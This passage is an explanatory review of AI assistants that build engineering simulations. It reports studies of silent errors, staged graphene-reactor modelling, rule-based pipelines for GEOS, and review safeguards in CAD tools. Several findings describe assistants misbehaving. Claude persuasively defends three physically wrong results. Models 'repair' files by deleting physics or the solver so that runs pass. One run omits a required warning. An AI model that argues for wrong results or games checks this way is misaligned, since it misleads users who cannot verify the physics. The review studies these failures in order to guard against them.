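The 3 fs step is a smaller mistake than the 10 fs step but a more dangerous one, because its results can end up in a design, while the 10 fs step only forces the user to rerun the simulation. The safe limit also depends on the masses of the atoms. In one task, Park and colleagues use 2 fs while hydrogen has the mass of its heavier isotope tritium and 1 fs once it has its normal mass again, so no single limit would suit the whole simulation.

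### How often runs fail silently

Park and colleagues built Paimon, a system in which GPT-5 plans a simulation and assigns the parts to other agents, one for each scientific program. In each of 30 runs, they had it calculate how fast lithium ions diffuse through three battery solvents. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions also did 30 runs.

| Outcome | Paimon | Single agent |
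|---|---|---|
| No error, or only benign ones | 26 | 17 |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |
| Silent error | 4 | 12 |

Four of Paimon's 26 acceptable runs had benign errors. Across both systems, 16 of the 17 serious failures were silent. Paimon was run 30 times, so its true rate of silent errors could be from about 5% to 30%. The figures also cover only one type of calculation, and Park and colleagues point out that a single agent could achieve a better result than theirs did.

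In some runs, whether an error was benign or silent depended on whether the final report included a warning. The instructions required Paimon to run a longer simulation if a measure of how well a line fitted the data was below 0.97. In seven runs, the value was slightly too low. Paimon extended the simulation in three of them. In another three, it reported the result with a warning that the fit was inadequate, which the researchers classed as benign. In the seventh, it reported the result without the warning, a silent error because the user had no way of knowing that the fit was inadequate.

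A single wrong option can also make almost every run give a wrong result. In a separate test, an agent based on GPT-5-mini wrote 100 LAMMPS scripts to track the movement of lithium ions, and only one was correct. The other 99 used an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions instead of that of the whole system. The scripts ran, and the option's name made it look correct. When GPT-5 added notes to the software documentation that the agent consulted, the pass rate rose to 66%.

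Wrong results were also more common than failed runs in the mechanics tests by Gerstmayr and colleagues. For the eight best open-weight models, an average of 9.9% of tasks never ran successfully, while 17.1% ran but had physical errors that were hard to detect.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* also found that wrong physics was common, in tests on 220 simulations for MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the input files and repaired them using only the software's error messages. Between 74% and 83% of the files then ran, but about half of those had the wrong physics (39% to 40% of all cases). Both standards are rough, because a file could count as running if no error appeared within two seconds, and as wrong if it scored below 0.85 out of 1 for agreement with the intended equations and conditions.

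The same paper explains how a repair can replace an error that stops the run with one that gives a wrong result without warning. If part of a file refers to a material property that doesn't exist, a model often removes the error by deleting that part. In one example, the model deleted the term for change over time, so the file ran but calculated a final steady state instead of the process leading up to it.

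### A beginner simulates a graphene reactor

Chiang and He followed one such project from start to finish in April and May 2026. The aim was to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow at low pressure through a tube 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide. The middle 40 cm is at 1273 K, about 1,000 °C. Methane breaks down on a piece of copper foil inside the tube and leaves carbon on it, while hydrogen etches some of the carbon away.

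The researcher who worked with the assistants had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C. They had no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE or any other finite element program. They worked with GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in OpenAI's Codex and with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, under three conditions:

- Direct prompting: one prompt asked for the complete simulation.
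- Stages without literature: the researcher built the simulation in six stages, giving the assistant only the geometry and process settings.
- Stages with literature: the prompts also contained four requirements taken from published research, such as the form of the equation for gas transport.

For each stage, Chiang and He set a numerical criterion before work began.

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion |
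|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends and 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No change in methane without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Velocity at the centre is twice the inlet velocity, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Transport in expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%; no change in methane without a reaction |
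| 6 | Surface reaction | Graphene covers between 0 and 100% of the copper; methane balances within 0.3%; without a reaction, the result matches Stage 5 |

The assistant wrote a complete input file for each stage. The researcher ran it, compared the result with the criterion and either moved on or asked for a correction.

Direct prompting failed every time with both assistants, and the failures were obvious because the simulation never converged. Building in stages produced simulations that converged, but most of the remaining problems occurred without warning. Chiang and He call a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics a "false summit". They use "silent drift" for an unchecked value or assumption that passes from one stage to the next.

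### Methane that vanished without a reaction

One wrong result came from a missing density in the transport equation. The flow carries a mass of methane ρuY through each square metre per second, where ρ is the gas density, u the gas velocity and Y the mass fraction of methane. The conservative form of the equation, which keeps track of mass, therefore uses ∇·(ρuY). Without access to literature, both assistants used ∇·(uY), which is valid for a gas of constant density but not for one that expands.

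In a straight tube with no diffusion or reactions, for example, the correct equation keeps ρuY constant along the tube. Since no gas is lost, ρu is also constant, so Y can't change. The wrong equation keeps uY constant instead. Heating the gas from 300 K to 1273 K makes it expand and speed up by a factor of 1273/300 ≈ 4.24. Under the wrong equation, Y then falls to 1/4.24, or about 24%, of its initial value, as if about 76% of the methane had been consumed.

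Chiang and He report a false depletion of 73%, close to this estimate, but their explanation is incomplete. They attribute the depletion to a version of the simulation that had effectively lost its flow term, leaving only diffusion. The version that kept the faulty term showed a dip of only 0.7%. Diffusion spreads methane out but doesn't use it up, so diffusion alone can't explain the 73%.

Both plots looked right because the reactor is supposed to consume methane in its hot section. The smaller dip was centred on the copper foil, where the reaction takes place. A beginner who expects methane to run low there would take either plot as confirmation. In the corrected simulations, the methane level varied by only about 0.01%.

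Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because any remaining drop in methane must then be false. The Stage 5 criterion already required this test, yet Chiang and He list the error under both Stage 5 and Stage 6. Either the researcher didn't test every version, or a later input file brought the error back.

### How Claude defended three wrong versions

The other main false summit appeared in Stage 6, when Claude was working with the literature requirements. The simulation had to calculate θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers:

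dθ/dt = (deposition − etching)/Γ,

where Γ is the amount of carbon in a full layer. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate has to include the factor (1 − θ), which slows growth as the surface fills up.

Claude's first version left out this factor and the etching by hydrogen. In the simulation, graphene covered the copper, but the methane level didn't change. The second version placed the reaction on an internal boundary where it had no effect, used a fixed methane level instead of the local one, and mixed up units, setting carbon's molar mass to 12 kg per mole instead of 0.012. The third inverted the molar mass in the formula for gas density, which made the graphene grow far too fast.

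Claude justified all three results with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies gas. A value far below 1 means the reaction is slow, so fresh methane arrives faster than the copper uses it and the methane level hardly changes. This explanation was hard to dismiss because it is partly true. The methane level hardly changes in the corrected simulation either. But a slow reaction can't explain why graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second.

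A short calculation would have shown that the third version formed the layer almost 200 times too fast. With the parameters in Claude's corrected simulation, bare copper takes up about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kg of methane per square metre per second, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles. A full layer contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre, so it should take roughly 90 seconds to form. Another rate in the paper implies a growth time of about half an hour, which would make the error even larger.

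When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude repeated its argument in more detail, then in different terms. Only a manual check of the equations and code revealed the errors. When faulty formulas had reduced deposition to almost nothing, GPT made a similar argument, both with and without literature. Asking an assistant whether its result makes sense can therefore make a wrong result more convincing.

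### A gas velocity four times too high

The clearest case of silent drift began in Stage 3 of GPT's work without literature. The tube receives 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. At the inlet temperature of 300 K and the much lower pressure in the tube, the same gas flows at about 1,750 cm³ per second. Dividing this flow by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives a velocity of 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

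GPT used 14.6 m/s. Chiang and He don't identify the cause, but the same calculation gives this value at the furnace temperature of 1273 K, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature.

The value then met three criteria, none of which depended on the actual speed. Stage 3 required the velocity at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet velocity, and 29.2 is twice 14.6 just as 6.9 is twice 3.45. Stage 4 also tested a ratio, comparing the increase in velocity with the fall in density. Stage 5 required the mass entering the tube to match the mass leaving it, which it does at any speed. The value would also have passed a dimension check.

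The error was discovered in Stage 6, thirteen prompts after it first appeared. Mass-balance checks can miss similar errors in other fields. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes simulations that passed the check while injecting carbon dioxide at 5 or 10 kg/s instead of the requested 2 kg/s.

### What the literature changed

The four requirements from the literature made the last stage much shorter.

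| | GPT without | GPT with | Claude without | Claude with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts, Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |
| Files that converged on the first run | about 52% | 100% | about 85% | 100% |

In Stage 6, GPT needed 91% fewer prompts and Claude 64% fewer. Much of GPT's effort in that stage shifted from finding errors to writing equations. Claude's total conversation turns rose from 35 to between 40 and 45 despite the fewer prompts, because each prompt led to a longer discussion of whether the result was right.

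The literature did not remove the silent errors, and all three of Claude's wrong versions came from the condition with literature. In Stage 5, Claude also left the density out of the diffusion term, although the prompt specified the equation for the flow term. The result in the last row of the table may even be a drawback, because convergence no longer helps to tell a good file from a bad one once every file converges on the first run.

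These numbers come from one researcher, one reactor and four staged attempts with 71 prompts in total. The researcher worked through every condition, may have learned from the earlier ones, and also classified the failures. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 partway through Stage 6 of the attempt without literature. If the attempt with literature came later, it benefited from the newer model, and the 91% overstates the effect of the literature.

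The study also could not count silent errors that nobody found. Chiang and He checked the final simulations against conservation laws and known limits but did not calibrate the growth rates against measurements, so other errors may remain. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about assistants in general. The study's accounts of individual errors are much more convincing, because anyone can follow the equations and see why each wrong result looked right.

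### The users who benefit most see the least

An engineer who would recognise a 73% loss of methane as impossible could probably have set up the simulation without help, so an assistant mainly saves them time. A beginner gains far more, because they couldn't have set it up alone. But the knowledge they lack is also what they would need to recognise wrong physics. Early interfaces avoided this problem by accident, because people without that knowledge couldn't set up a simulation and so had no results to misinterpret.

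Evidence from other fields supports this concern. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a user study of model-written rules for detecting network intrusions, skilled participants found the faults even when they had a lot to read, while less skilled participants struggled. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's ability to judge a model's output depended heavily on their knowledge of the subject. Their self-rated awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how much they trusted the output.

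Expertise is not a complete safeguard either. Park and colleagues cite a comparison in which research groups simulated the same materials and got results that differed by more than chance could explain, partly because they chose different procedures. The beginner in the graphene study lacked experience but had a list of numbers that the simulation had to match, and did eventually find the errors described here.

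### Checks fixed in advance

A check written before the run can replace some of this expertise. An expert can write it once for many users, who can then apply it with arithmetic rather than judgement. It also gives the user a reason to reject a persuasive explanation. For example, if methane changes by more than 0.01% with the reaction switched off, the transport equation is wrong, even if the assistant uses Damköhler numbers to explain the change.

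The graphene study also shows how such checks fail. The wrong velocity met the criteria for three stages. Claude's third version kept the coverage between 0 and 100% and balanced the methane almost perfectly, so it met at least two of the three criteria for Stage 6, but none of the three concerned the speed of growth. The rule that the velocity at the centre is twice the inlet velocity holds only for a round tube. The final simulations used a flat, two-dimensional section, for which the theoretical ratio is 1.5. A beginner is unlikely to notice that, so someone who knows the subject still has to write the checks.

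Language models do not yet write dependable checks of their own work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write finite element code, test it and decide when to submit it. Of roughly 930 submissions, 249 were wrong. A panel of other models then classified the testing faults in these submissions, many of which had more than one. In 73.1%, the tests didn't cover enough of the task. In 70.3%, the model relied on general consistency checks, which wrong code can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code.

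Giving the tests to a separate agent that couldn't see the code produced the best scores in the study. The best pair got all three attempts right in an estimated 88.8% of cases, compared with at most 78.8% for a single agent. But the models in that pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were not among the six tested as single agents, so part of the gain may come from better models.

Oza and colleagues tested fixed checks more directly with CFD Forge, their system for OpenFOAM. They altered the records of a sound simulation of supersonic flow one item at a time, for example by marking the solver as unfinished. The data given to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite included 13 of these faults. When the model judged the simulation by itself, it accepted 12 of the 13 faulty records every time, usually because the run had reached its planned end time. When the fixed checks decided, the system accepted none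 of them.

This result shows that a small model can overlook a fault stated in its input. It is weaker evidence of how good the checks are, because the researchers planted faults in quantities that the checks already measured, and a simple rule with no language model did equally well. Checks can also be faulty. In one session, a check wrongly flagged a normal start-up message as a fatal error and rejected a healthy simulation, and the model accepted the rejection because it had been instructed to trust the checks.

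Checks also catch only the problems that someone thought to look for. In a simulation of turbulent flow around a cube, the average drag had settled, which would normally suggest that the run was long enough. But the sideways force was still growing, so the flow had not fully developed. Oza and colleagues wrote the check that detects this only after they had seen the data. Similarly, Chiang and He proposed comparing the growth time with a hand calculation only after Claude's graphene had grown too fast.

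## Dividing the work between the language model, fixed rules and human review

A check can reject a wrong simulation only after the language model has produced it. Many errors can be prevented if the model only interprets the user's request and ordinary code does the calculating and building as well as the checking. People can then concentrate on whatever the model and the code can't settle. This division has worked very well on problems that its rules cover, but someone has to write the rules, and vendors rarely count the time spent reviewing the results.

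### What the model extracts and what code computes

In November 2026, Taverniers and colleagues tested this division of work on carbon dioxide storage problems in GEOS, an open-source program that simulates fluids and stresses in underground rock. GEOS reads its settings from an XML file, a text file of nested, labelled elements. The file's schema defines about 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases, so a language model can easily write settings that no longer exist.

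In this system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts the geometry, fluids, well settings and duration from the request and writes the parts of the file that no rule covers. Ordinary code assigns materials to regions, converts units, calculates the starting conditions and checks the result. If the request leaves a choice open, the code applies a written default. If the code detects an ambiguity for which it has no rule, it stops for clarification.

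The starting pressure is a good example of a value that code should calculate. One request sets the pressure at atmospheric level, 101,325 Pa, at the top of a block of rock 5 km deep that is full of brine. Below that, the pressure rises with the weight of the brine. For a constant density ρ, the pressure at depth h is

p = 101,325 + ρgh.

With an illustrative density of 1,050 kg/m³, the pressure 2 km down is about 20.7 MPa. The request also requires the pressure in the injection well to stay below 1.2 times the initial pressure of the surrounding rock, a limit of 24.8 MPa at that depth. If a language model set the well pressure to 25 MPa, a plausible round number, it would break this requirement. Code can take the density from the same fluid model that GEOS will use, so the starting pressure and the well settings agree with the simulation.

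### Eighty attempts in four set-ups

The main experiment used two problems, each covering 365 days. In one, a plume of CO₂ rises through brine. In the other, one well injects CO₂ and another draws fluid out. The researchers ran each problem ten times in each of four set-ups, making 80 attempts in total. Each successive set-up added one part of the system. An attempt counted as accepted if the simulation finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request, all without human help.

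| Set-up | Schema-valid | Plume accepted | Two wells accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without documentation | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Documentation and examples added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Structural corrections by code added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Values computed by code added | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Documentation and examples solved the formatting problem, but every simulation was still unacceptable. Even with the structural corrections, all ten plume files had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well files broke the required relation between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth exceeded a pressure limit before the run started.

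The structural corrections appear to add nothing in the table because of the order in which the researchers added the parts. In a separate comparison, they took 20 saved files, let code compute the values, and switched only the corrections on and off. All 20 files led to accepted simulations with the corrections, but only nine did without them, and those nine were all plumes. Without the corrections, the two-well files failed because they lacked a pressure calculation that the computed well settings relied on.

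Twenty successes in 20 attempts don't rule out a fairly high failure rate, since a system that fails one time in ten could easily produce the same result. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 83.9% to 100%. Its lower end, for n successes in n attempts, is n/(n + 1.96²), or 20/23.84.

The acceptance criteria also included the initial pressures and well settings that the code was written to compute, so the increase from 0 to 20 partly confirms that the rules work as intended. But the rules could not guarantee success by themselves, because the model still had to extract the right parameters and write the rest of the file, and GEOS had to complete the run.

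### Possible simulations and requested ones

A simulation is physically admissible if its values and their combinations are possible under the laws of physics and the limits of the software. An admissible simulation can still be unfaithful to the user's request. For example, a 110 mm concrete wall is admissible even if the user asked for 140 mm.

The GEOS files that injected CO₂ at the wrong rate, mentioned earlier as a case that mass balance missed, show the difference. They came from the system's development, not from the 80 attempts. The request was for 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. That amounts to

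2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg.

The files set the CO₂ injection rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop injection when they should have. At 10 kg/s for all 3,650 days, the total would be about 3.15 billion kg, or 12.5 times too much. The mass-balance check compares the increase in stored CO₂ with the amount injected in the simulation, and these matched because both were wrong by the same factor.

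Only a comparison with the request can reveal this error. The revised system uses code to build the injection schedule, checks the rate and dates in the file, and then compares the stored CO₂ with the requested 252 million kg. All five new runs passed, with mismatches below one part in a million. The median run took 2.4 minutes from request to validated result.

Some input errors leave no trace in the output. The researchers put seven defects into a valid file, one at a time, and skipped the input checks that normally precede a run. Four defects stopped GEOS at the start, and the physics checks caught a fifth. The other two went undetected. One was a negative density for solid rock, which the physics checks missed because they read only the fluid's density. The normal input checks would have rejected it.

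The other defect gave the caprock, the layer meant to seal in the CO₂, the permeability of the storage rock below it. The output matched that of the valid file because the leaky seal didn't affect the checked quantities within the simulated time, but it could matter a great deal in a longer simulation of leakage. A simple range check can't catch this error because the value is valid for another layer, so the code has to compare each layer's permeability with the request. One of the system's own checks catches most unit errors but misses this one, because it passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value.

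Numerical settings can cause a similar problem. In another test, the researchers made the initial time step 1,000 times longer and switched off a feature that stabilises the solver. The simulation finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the baseline by up to 8.57%, well over the comparison's 1% limit. An engineer with a new project usually doesn't have a trusted baseline for this comparison.

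### Repairs that change one thing

A language model can also compromise fidelity when it fixes an error. During development, a model rewrote an entire GEOS file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver. The new file produced no warnings because GEOS exited without taking any time steps. The deleted time term in the MOOSE tests was the same kind of repair.

Taverniers and colleagues therefore restrict repairs to a supplied file as follows:

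1. Code picks out the error messages and the surrounding lines of the log.
2. If a written rule covers the error, code applies it.
3. Otherwise, the language model reads the request, the file and the messages, and proposes one edit to a named element or attribute.
4. Code makes the edit on a copy, checks it against the schema and the physical limits, and confirms that required content is still there.
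5. If the copy fails a check, the current file stays as it was. If it passes, GEOS runs again.

The system doesn't repeat an edit that has already failed, and it sends the problem to a person when it reaches a limit on attempts. It can also refer a request to a person before building anything. In one test, the system recognised a conflict in a request that required two incompatible GEOS features and ruled out the alternatives.

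To test the repairs, the researchers broke a reference in one copy of a two-well file, removed a table from another copy, and broke a reference in a file that coupled fluid flow to rock deformation. All three defects stopped GEOS. With repair switched on, the model fixed each defect with a single edit, and the simulations passed. The repaired flow-and-deformation simulation matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement. Repair left two valid files unchanged.

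Three repairs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers chose the defects to suit existing repair methods. All three defects also stopped the run, so an error message pointed to them. The 80 attempts add no evidence on repair, because it was switched off, and the 20 fully prepared simulations ran the first time anyway.

The restriction to a single edit doesn't apply to files the language model generated itself, for which it may return a revised file. A check prevents the model from removing solvers, initial conditions or all the wells, but it can still change values. A repair could therefore make a simulation run by changing a number the user had specified, and only the fidelity checks would reveal the change.

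### Recording where each value came from

When the code in the GEOS system supplies a default, it logs the component, field, value and reason, so a reviewer can go through these assumptions without reading the whole file. But if Claude writes a value that the user never mentioned, the log has no entry for it, and in the file it looks the same as the values the user requested.

This is a serious gap, because an expert has already considered the defaults in the log, while the values that most need review are the ones the model invented. A reviewer who sees a short, sensible log may assume that it is complete. Even when an assumption is logged, the run can start without anyone approving it.

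As a remedy, Taverniers and colleagues propose an intermediate record that links every value to its origin and follows it through later changes. For the wall in the first section, such a record might look like this (the sources are illustrative):

| Item | Value in the file | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete thickness | 140 mm | User's request |
| Side of the insulation | Exterior | User's request |
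| Insulation thickness | 100 mm | Language model |
| Conductivity of mineral wool | 0.035 W/(m·K) | Material library |
| Wall height | 3 m | Office default |

The language model shouldn't fill in the source column by itself, since it could label its own guess as the user's request. For values marked as requested, the program could require an exact quotation from the user's sentence and check that it occurs there. This check would accept "140 mm" but reject a made-up "100 mm" that isn't in the sentence. It wouldn't settle what the 140 mm refers to, but the reviewer would see "concrete thickness" next to the number and could object.

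### How far the rules reach

The two problems in the GEOS experiment helped shape the rules, so the 20 out of 20 result doesn't show how the system would do on a problem its developers had never seen. All the attempts also used the same language model. In a single demonstration with three faults in the rock, the system went from a written description to an accepted simulation in 10.9 minutes, but it needed further rules for contact between the fault surfaces. None of the faults opened or slid, which would have been the harder case.

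Tests with OpenFOAM suggest that the approach carries over to other software if someone writes new rules. For a simulation of water released by a collapsing dam, written guidance alone gave a pass rate of 10%. Adding code that built part of the input raised it to 50% for smooth flow and 60% for turbulent flow. With complete example cases, ten out of ten runs passed. A heat-transfer problem needed 56 consistent files, and the language model produced only about 43 even with a complete example to follow. None of its five attempts ran until code supplied the missing files, after which all five ran.

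Rules and checks can contain errors too. The physics checks detected all 15 violations in a direct test and raised no false alarms, but they were given the numbers and didn't have to read them from simulation files. Separately, the researchers reran an expert's benchmark simulation and calculated seven CO₂ quantities from the saved files. One agreed with the published history to within 1.6%, while the other six had errors of 50% to 168%. The extraction method may be responsible, since the published values came from inside the simulator, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

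Language models also helped write the rules. Taverniers and colleagues used Claude Code and Codex, under the lead author's direction, to develop the code that prepares and checks files. Calculations and checks therefore still use the models' work, but that work happens earlier, when an expert can test a rule once before thousands of runs depend on it.

### One description for three programs

An intermediate record can also serve several programs. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS, three programs that calculate forces in building frames. Agents based on GPT-OSS 120B turn a written description of a frame into one JSON file that lists the frame's nodes, supports, members, materials and loads. Other agents, mostly based on Llama 3.3 70B, translate this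 file into a script for each program.

The separation is useful because the programs organise the same frame differently. OpenSees and SAP2000 define each node and member directly. ETABS first defines the storeys of a building and then assigns columns and beams to them, so the system has an extra agent that rearranges the JSON by storey.

The researchers tested 20 frames ten times each and compared their system with two general models that wrote the scripts directly.

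| System | OpenSees | SAP2000 | ETABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared JSON | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros reflect file-format errors more than engineering errors. SAP2000, for example, requires a table called "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS" and rejects GPT-5.2's "LOAD PATTERNS". The agents in the shared-JSON system had the syntax rules in their prompts, whereas the general models received only the problem and the required file type, so the comparison favours the new system. The OpenSees column is fairer because both general models could write that format reasonably well. GPT-5.2's scripts ran 51% of the time but were correct only 18% of the time. One extended a beam across a bay that should have had fewer storeys.

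Geng and colleagues also use language models for the translation, although turning a finished list of nodes into commands is mechanical work. The percentages correspond to five failures in 200 OpenSees scripts, two in 200 ETABS scripts and none for SAP2000. If the three scripts in each trial came from the same JSON file, that file must have been right every time, since no SAP2000 script failed, and all seven failures arose in translation. The paper's explanation, differences in syntax, fits this. A conventional translation program would probably have prevented these failures.

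The first stage was also easy in these tests, because every description followed a fixed template that gave all the values, and every frame consisted of vertical columns and horizontal beams.

Geng and colleagues suggest that engineers can gain confidence by comparing the results from the three programs, as many already do by hand. This helps to rule out a faulty translation of the JSON, but it can miss errors in the JSON itself. If the JSON contains a load of 10 kN where the user asked for 100 kN, all three programs will calculate the same wrong forces, so someone still has to compare the JSON with the request.

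### Repeating until the checks pass

NADIA-S, the wall assistant from the first section, shows how easily a repair loop can produce a perfect score. Its predecessor, NADIA, used the requested structural material in 92.50% of the 240 walls it generated, and the structural thickness was acceptable in 91.66%. With its repair loop, NADIA-S scored 100% on both.

A loop that stops only when a wall meets both rules would score 100% on those rules even if only one attempt in ten passed, as long as the number of attempts was unlimited. If NADIA-S fails as often as NADIA and the two kinds of failure are independent, about 85% of first attempts pass (0.925 × 0.9166), and a wall takes 1.2 attempts on average. The loop is therefore worth having, because it adds few attempts. But the score's value as evidence depends on how many attempts the loop took and how good the walls were in other respects, and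 Lee and colleagues report neither.

Repetition doesn't improve anything the rules ignore, such as the side the insulation is on. It also has a limit when a check catches only some errors of every kind. In the first section's example, a check that catches half of the bad walls and allows one retry raises the share of right ones from 77% to about 86%. With unlimited retries, it would be

0.774/(0.774 + 0.226 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87.

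All the walls would then pass the check, but 13% of them would still be wrong, so a better check would help much more than further attempts.

### Previews and confirmation in current products

Errors that get past the rules reach the user, and current products differ in when the user can stop them. In its guide to the assistant in Fusion, a CAD program for product design, Autodesk recommends a routine called "Ask, confirm, execute". The user asks for a plan, checks that it has the right edges and units, and then tells the assistant to go ahead. This safeguard depends on the user remembering to ask for a plan in the prompt. The guide is for a preview version that Autodesk expects to change.

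Mira, an agent for Revit from the company Pirros, has built-in permissions for each tool, which can be set to Allow, Ask or Deny, according to Pirros' *Mira Tool Permissions*. By default, tools that only read the building model run without the user's approval, while tools that change something need it. Mira can also write and compile new C# code during a session, but it needs approval each time. Users can't turn off this requirement, though they can block the feature.

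A permission prompt shows the user what kind of action is coming, but not enough to judge whether it is right. An architect who allows Mira to run new code sees a description of its purpose. If the code passes 140 to Revit without converting it to feet, the description will be just as reassuring. Users can also get used to approving prompts. The short answer at the top of Pirros's help page is to click Allow. A table of values and sources like the one above would give the user specific values to question.

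According to Pirros' *Meet Mira the AI Agent for Revit*, Mira also shows a plan before it carries out several steps and takes a screenshot after most changes. A screenshot would reveal a wall 140 feet thick, but not a wrong thermal conductivity.

*Revit 2027*, BIMsmith's account of a hands-on test of Revit's own assistant, reports that tool calls appear on the screen as they run and get a check mark when complete. The user can also see the changes in the building model immediately. The check mark means only that the function finished, so a wall with its insulation mistakenly placed on the interior side gets one too.

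### Undo and change logs

Undo makes a mistake easy to fix if the user notices it soon. Pirros advertises that one undo command reverses a whole batch of Mira's changes. Bimwright, a connector between language models and Revit, also treats a batch as one step and cancels all of it if any command fails. This prevents half-finished edits, such as a wall type created without its wall.

Users don't always want one failure to cancel every edit, though. Arkance's *Take your Revit projects to the next level* describes a test in which Revit's assistant renumbered over 100 doors but reported that it couldn't renumber two, probably because they led outside. If those two counted as failures, an all-or-nothing rule would undo all the other changes. Edits that depend on one another should succeed or fail together, but independent edits can go ahead, with any exceptions listed.

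Changes are harder to undo once other people have the file. Mira changes only the user's local copy, and the changes reach the shared building model when the user next synchronises. Synchronisation is the natural point for a review, because colleagues may soon base their own work on an incorrect wall. Some actions can't be undone at all, and Autodesk's transparency cards, short fact sheets on its AI features, include an entry on irreversible actions. The cards also state whether a person can review the output before the final action, and whether the feature is unsuitable for safety-critical use.

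Logs help people trace errors that turn up later. Autodesk's *What's New in Revit 2027.1* (June 2026) reports that Revit's journal now records the start time, completion status and errors of every tool the assistant uses through MCP. The Undo menu labels changes made this way as AI, and users can interrupt the assistant with a Stop button. *What's New in Revit 2027.2* (July 2026) reports that the next update added clearer guidance on what the assistant can't do.

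These records make it much easier to see which changes the assistant made. But a silent error would appear in the journal as a successful operation. To trace a wrong wall back to its cause, a reviewer would also need the user's sentence, the assistant's interpretation of it and the source of each value.

### Who answers for the result

Vendors place the responsibility on the customer. Autodesk's FAQ for its assistant states that customers remain responsible for review, approval and final decisions. Its help page for InfoWater Pro, water-network modelling software, tells users to verify every response and says the assistant does not replace professional judgement. The terms for preview versions of the assistant, which Autodesk (2026) updated in February, exclude all warranties and warn of errors that may affect data.

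Other vendors take a similar position. Dassault Systèmes' *What's New in R2026x* says that the company's AI companions keep users in control. PLM Group's *AURA, LEO and MARIE*, an article on the companions in the CAD program SOLIDWORKS, says that the user is responsible for the final outcome.

The architect who writes the blog BIM Chapters (2026), a member of the American Institute of Architects' AI task force, argues that design professionals have to verify everything they stamp, whether it comes from a consultant, an employee or an AI. This is the architect's own view, not the institute's. It is surely right in principle, since the stamp would mean little if its owner could blame the software. But an architect can ask a consultant why a wall has 100 mm of insulation and expect the actual reason, whereas the graphene study showed that a language model may defend a wrong result with a convincing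 argument.

Making users responsible for checking the result also doesn't give them the knowledge to do it. In *How Natural Language Input Might Change DfAM and CNC* (Wong, 2026), Bart Van der Schueren, technology chief of the 3D-printing company Materialise, gives the example of a user who asks for a thinner wall. The software will most likely comply, so the user has to know how thin a wall their machine can print. A beginner may not know this limit, but it can be written into a rule. Toolpath, a company that Wong also covers, builds machining rules into its software and can tell users when their tools can't make a part.

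### Whether review uses up the time saved

The published savings are mostly estimates by people who sell or build the tools. Arkance puts the manual renumbering of its 100 doors at more than an hour, compared with seconds for the assistant. Khan (2025), in *Generative Design Proposals via LLM-BIM Integration*, a master's thesis, reports that conversational queries at the construction firm Kolektor Koling took minutes and replaced manual work that took hours. Both compare a person's working time with the assistant's running time. The real saving is smaller:

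time saved = manual time − prompting − review − corrections.

Suppose renumbering about 100 doors by hand takes 60 minutes, while writing the prompt takes one minute and a person then checks each door for 10 seconds. The review takes about 17 minutes, so using the model saves about 42 minutes before any corrections. If each check takes 35 seconds, using the model saves almost no time.

Checking only a sample is faster but misses rare errors. If two of the 100 numbers are wrong and the reviewer checks ten doors at random, the chance of finding at least one error is only about 19%. For door numbers, a short script can do better than either method. It can list every duplicate, every gap and every door whose number doesn't match its room, so the reviewer only has to deal with the exceptions.

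Simulations are harder to review because the reviewer needs to understand the physics. Taverniers and colleagues tested an extra reviewer, a language model based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that read each GEOS file before the run. They gave it 12 valid files and 12 that contradicted the request in a way the fixed checks didn't cover. It found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person.

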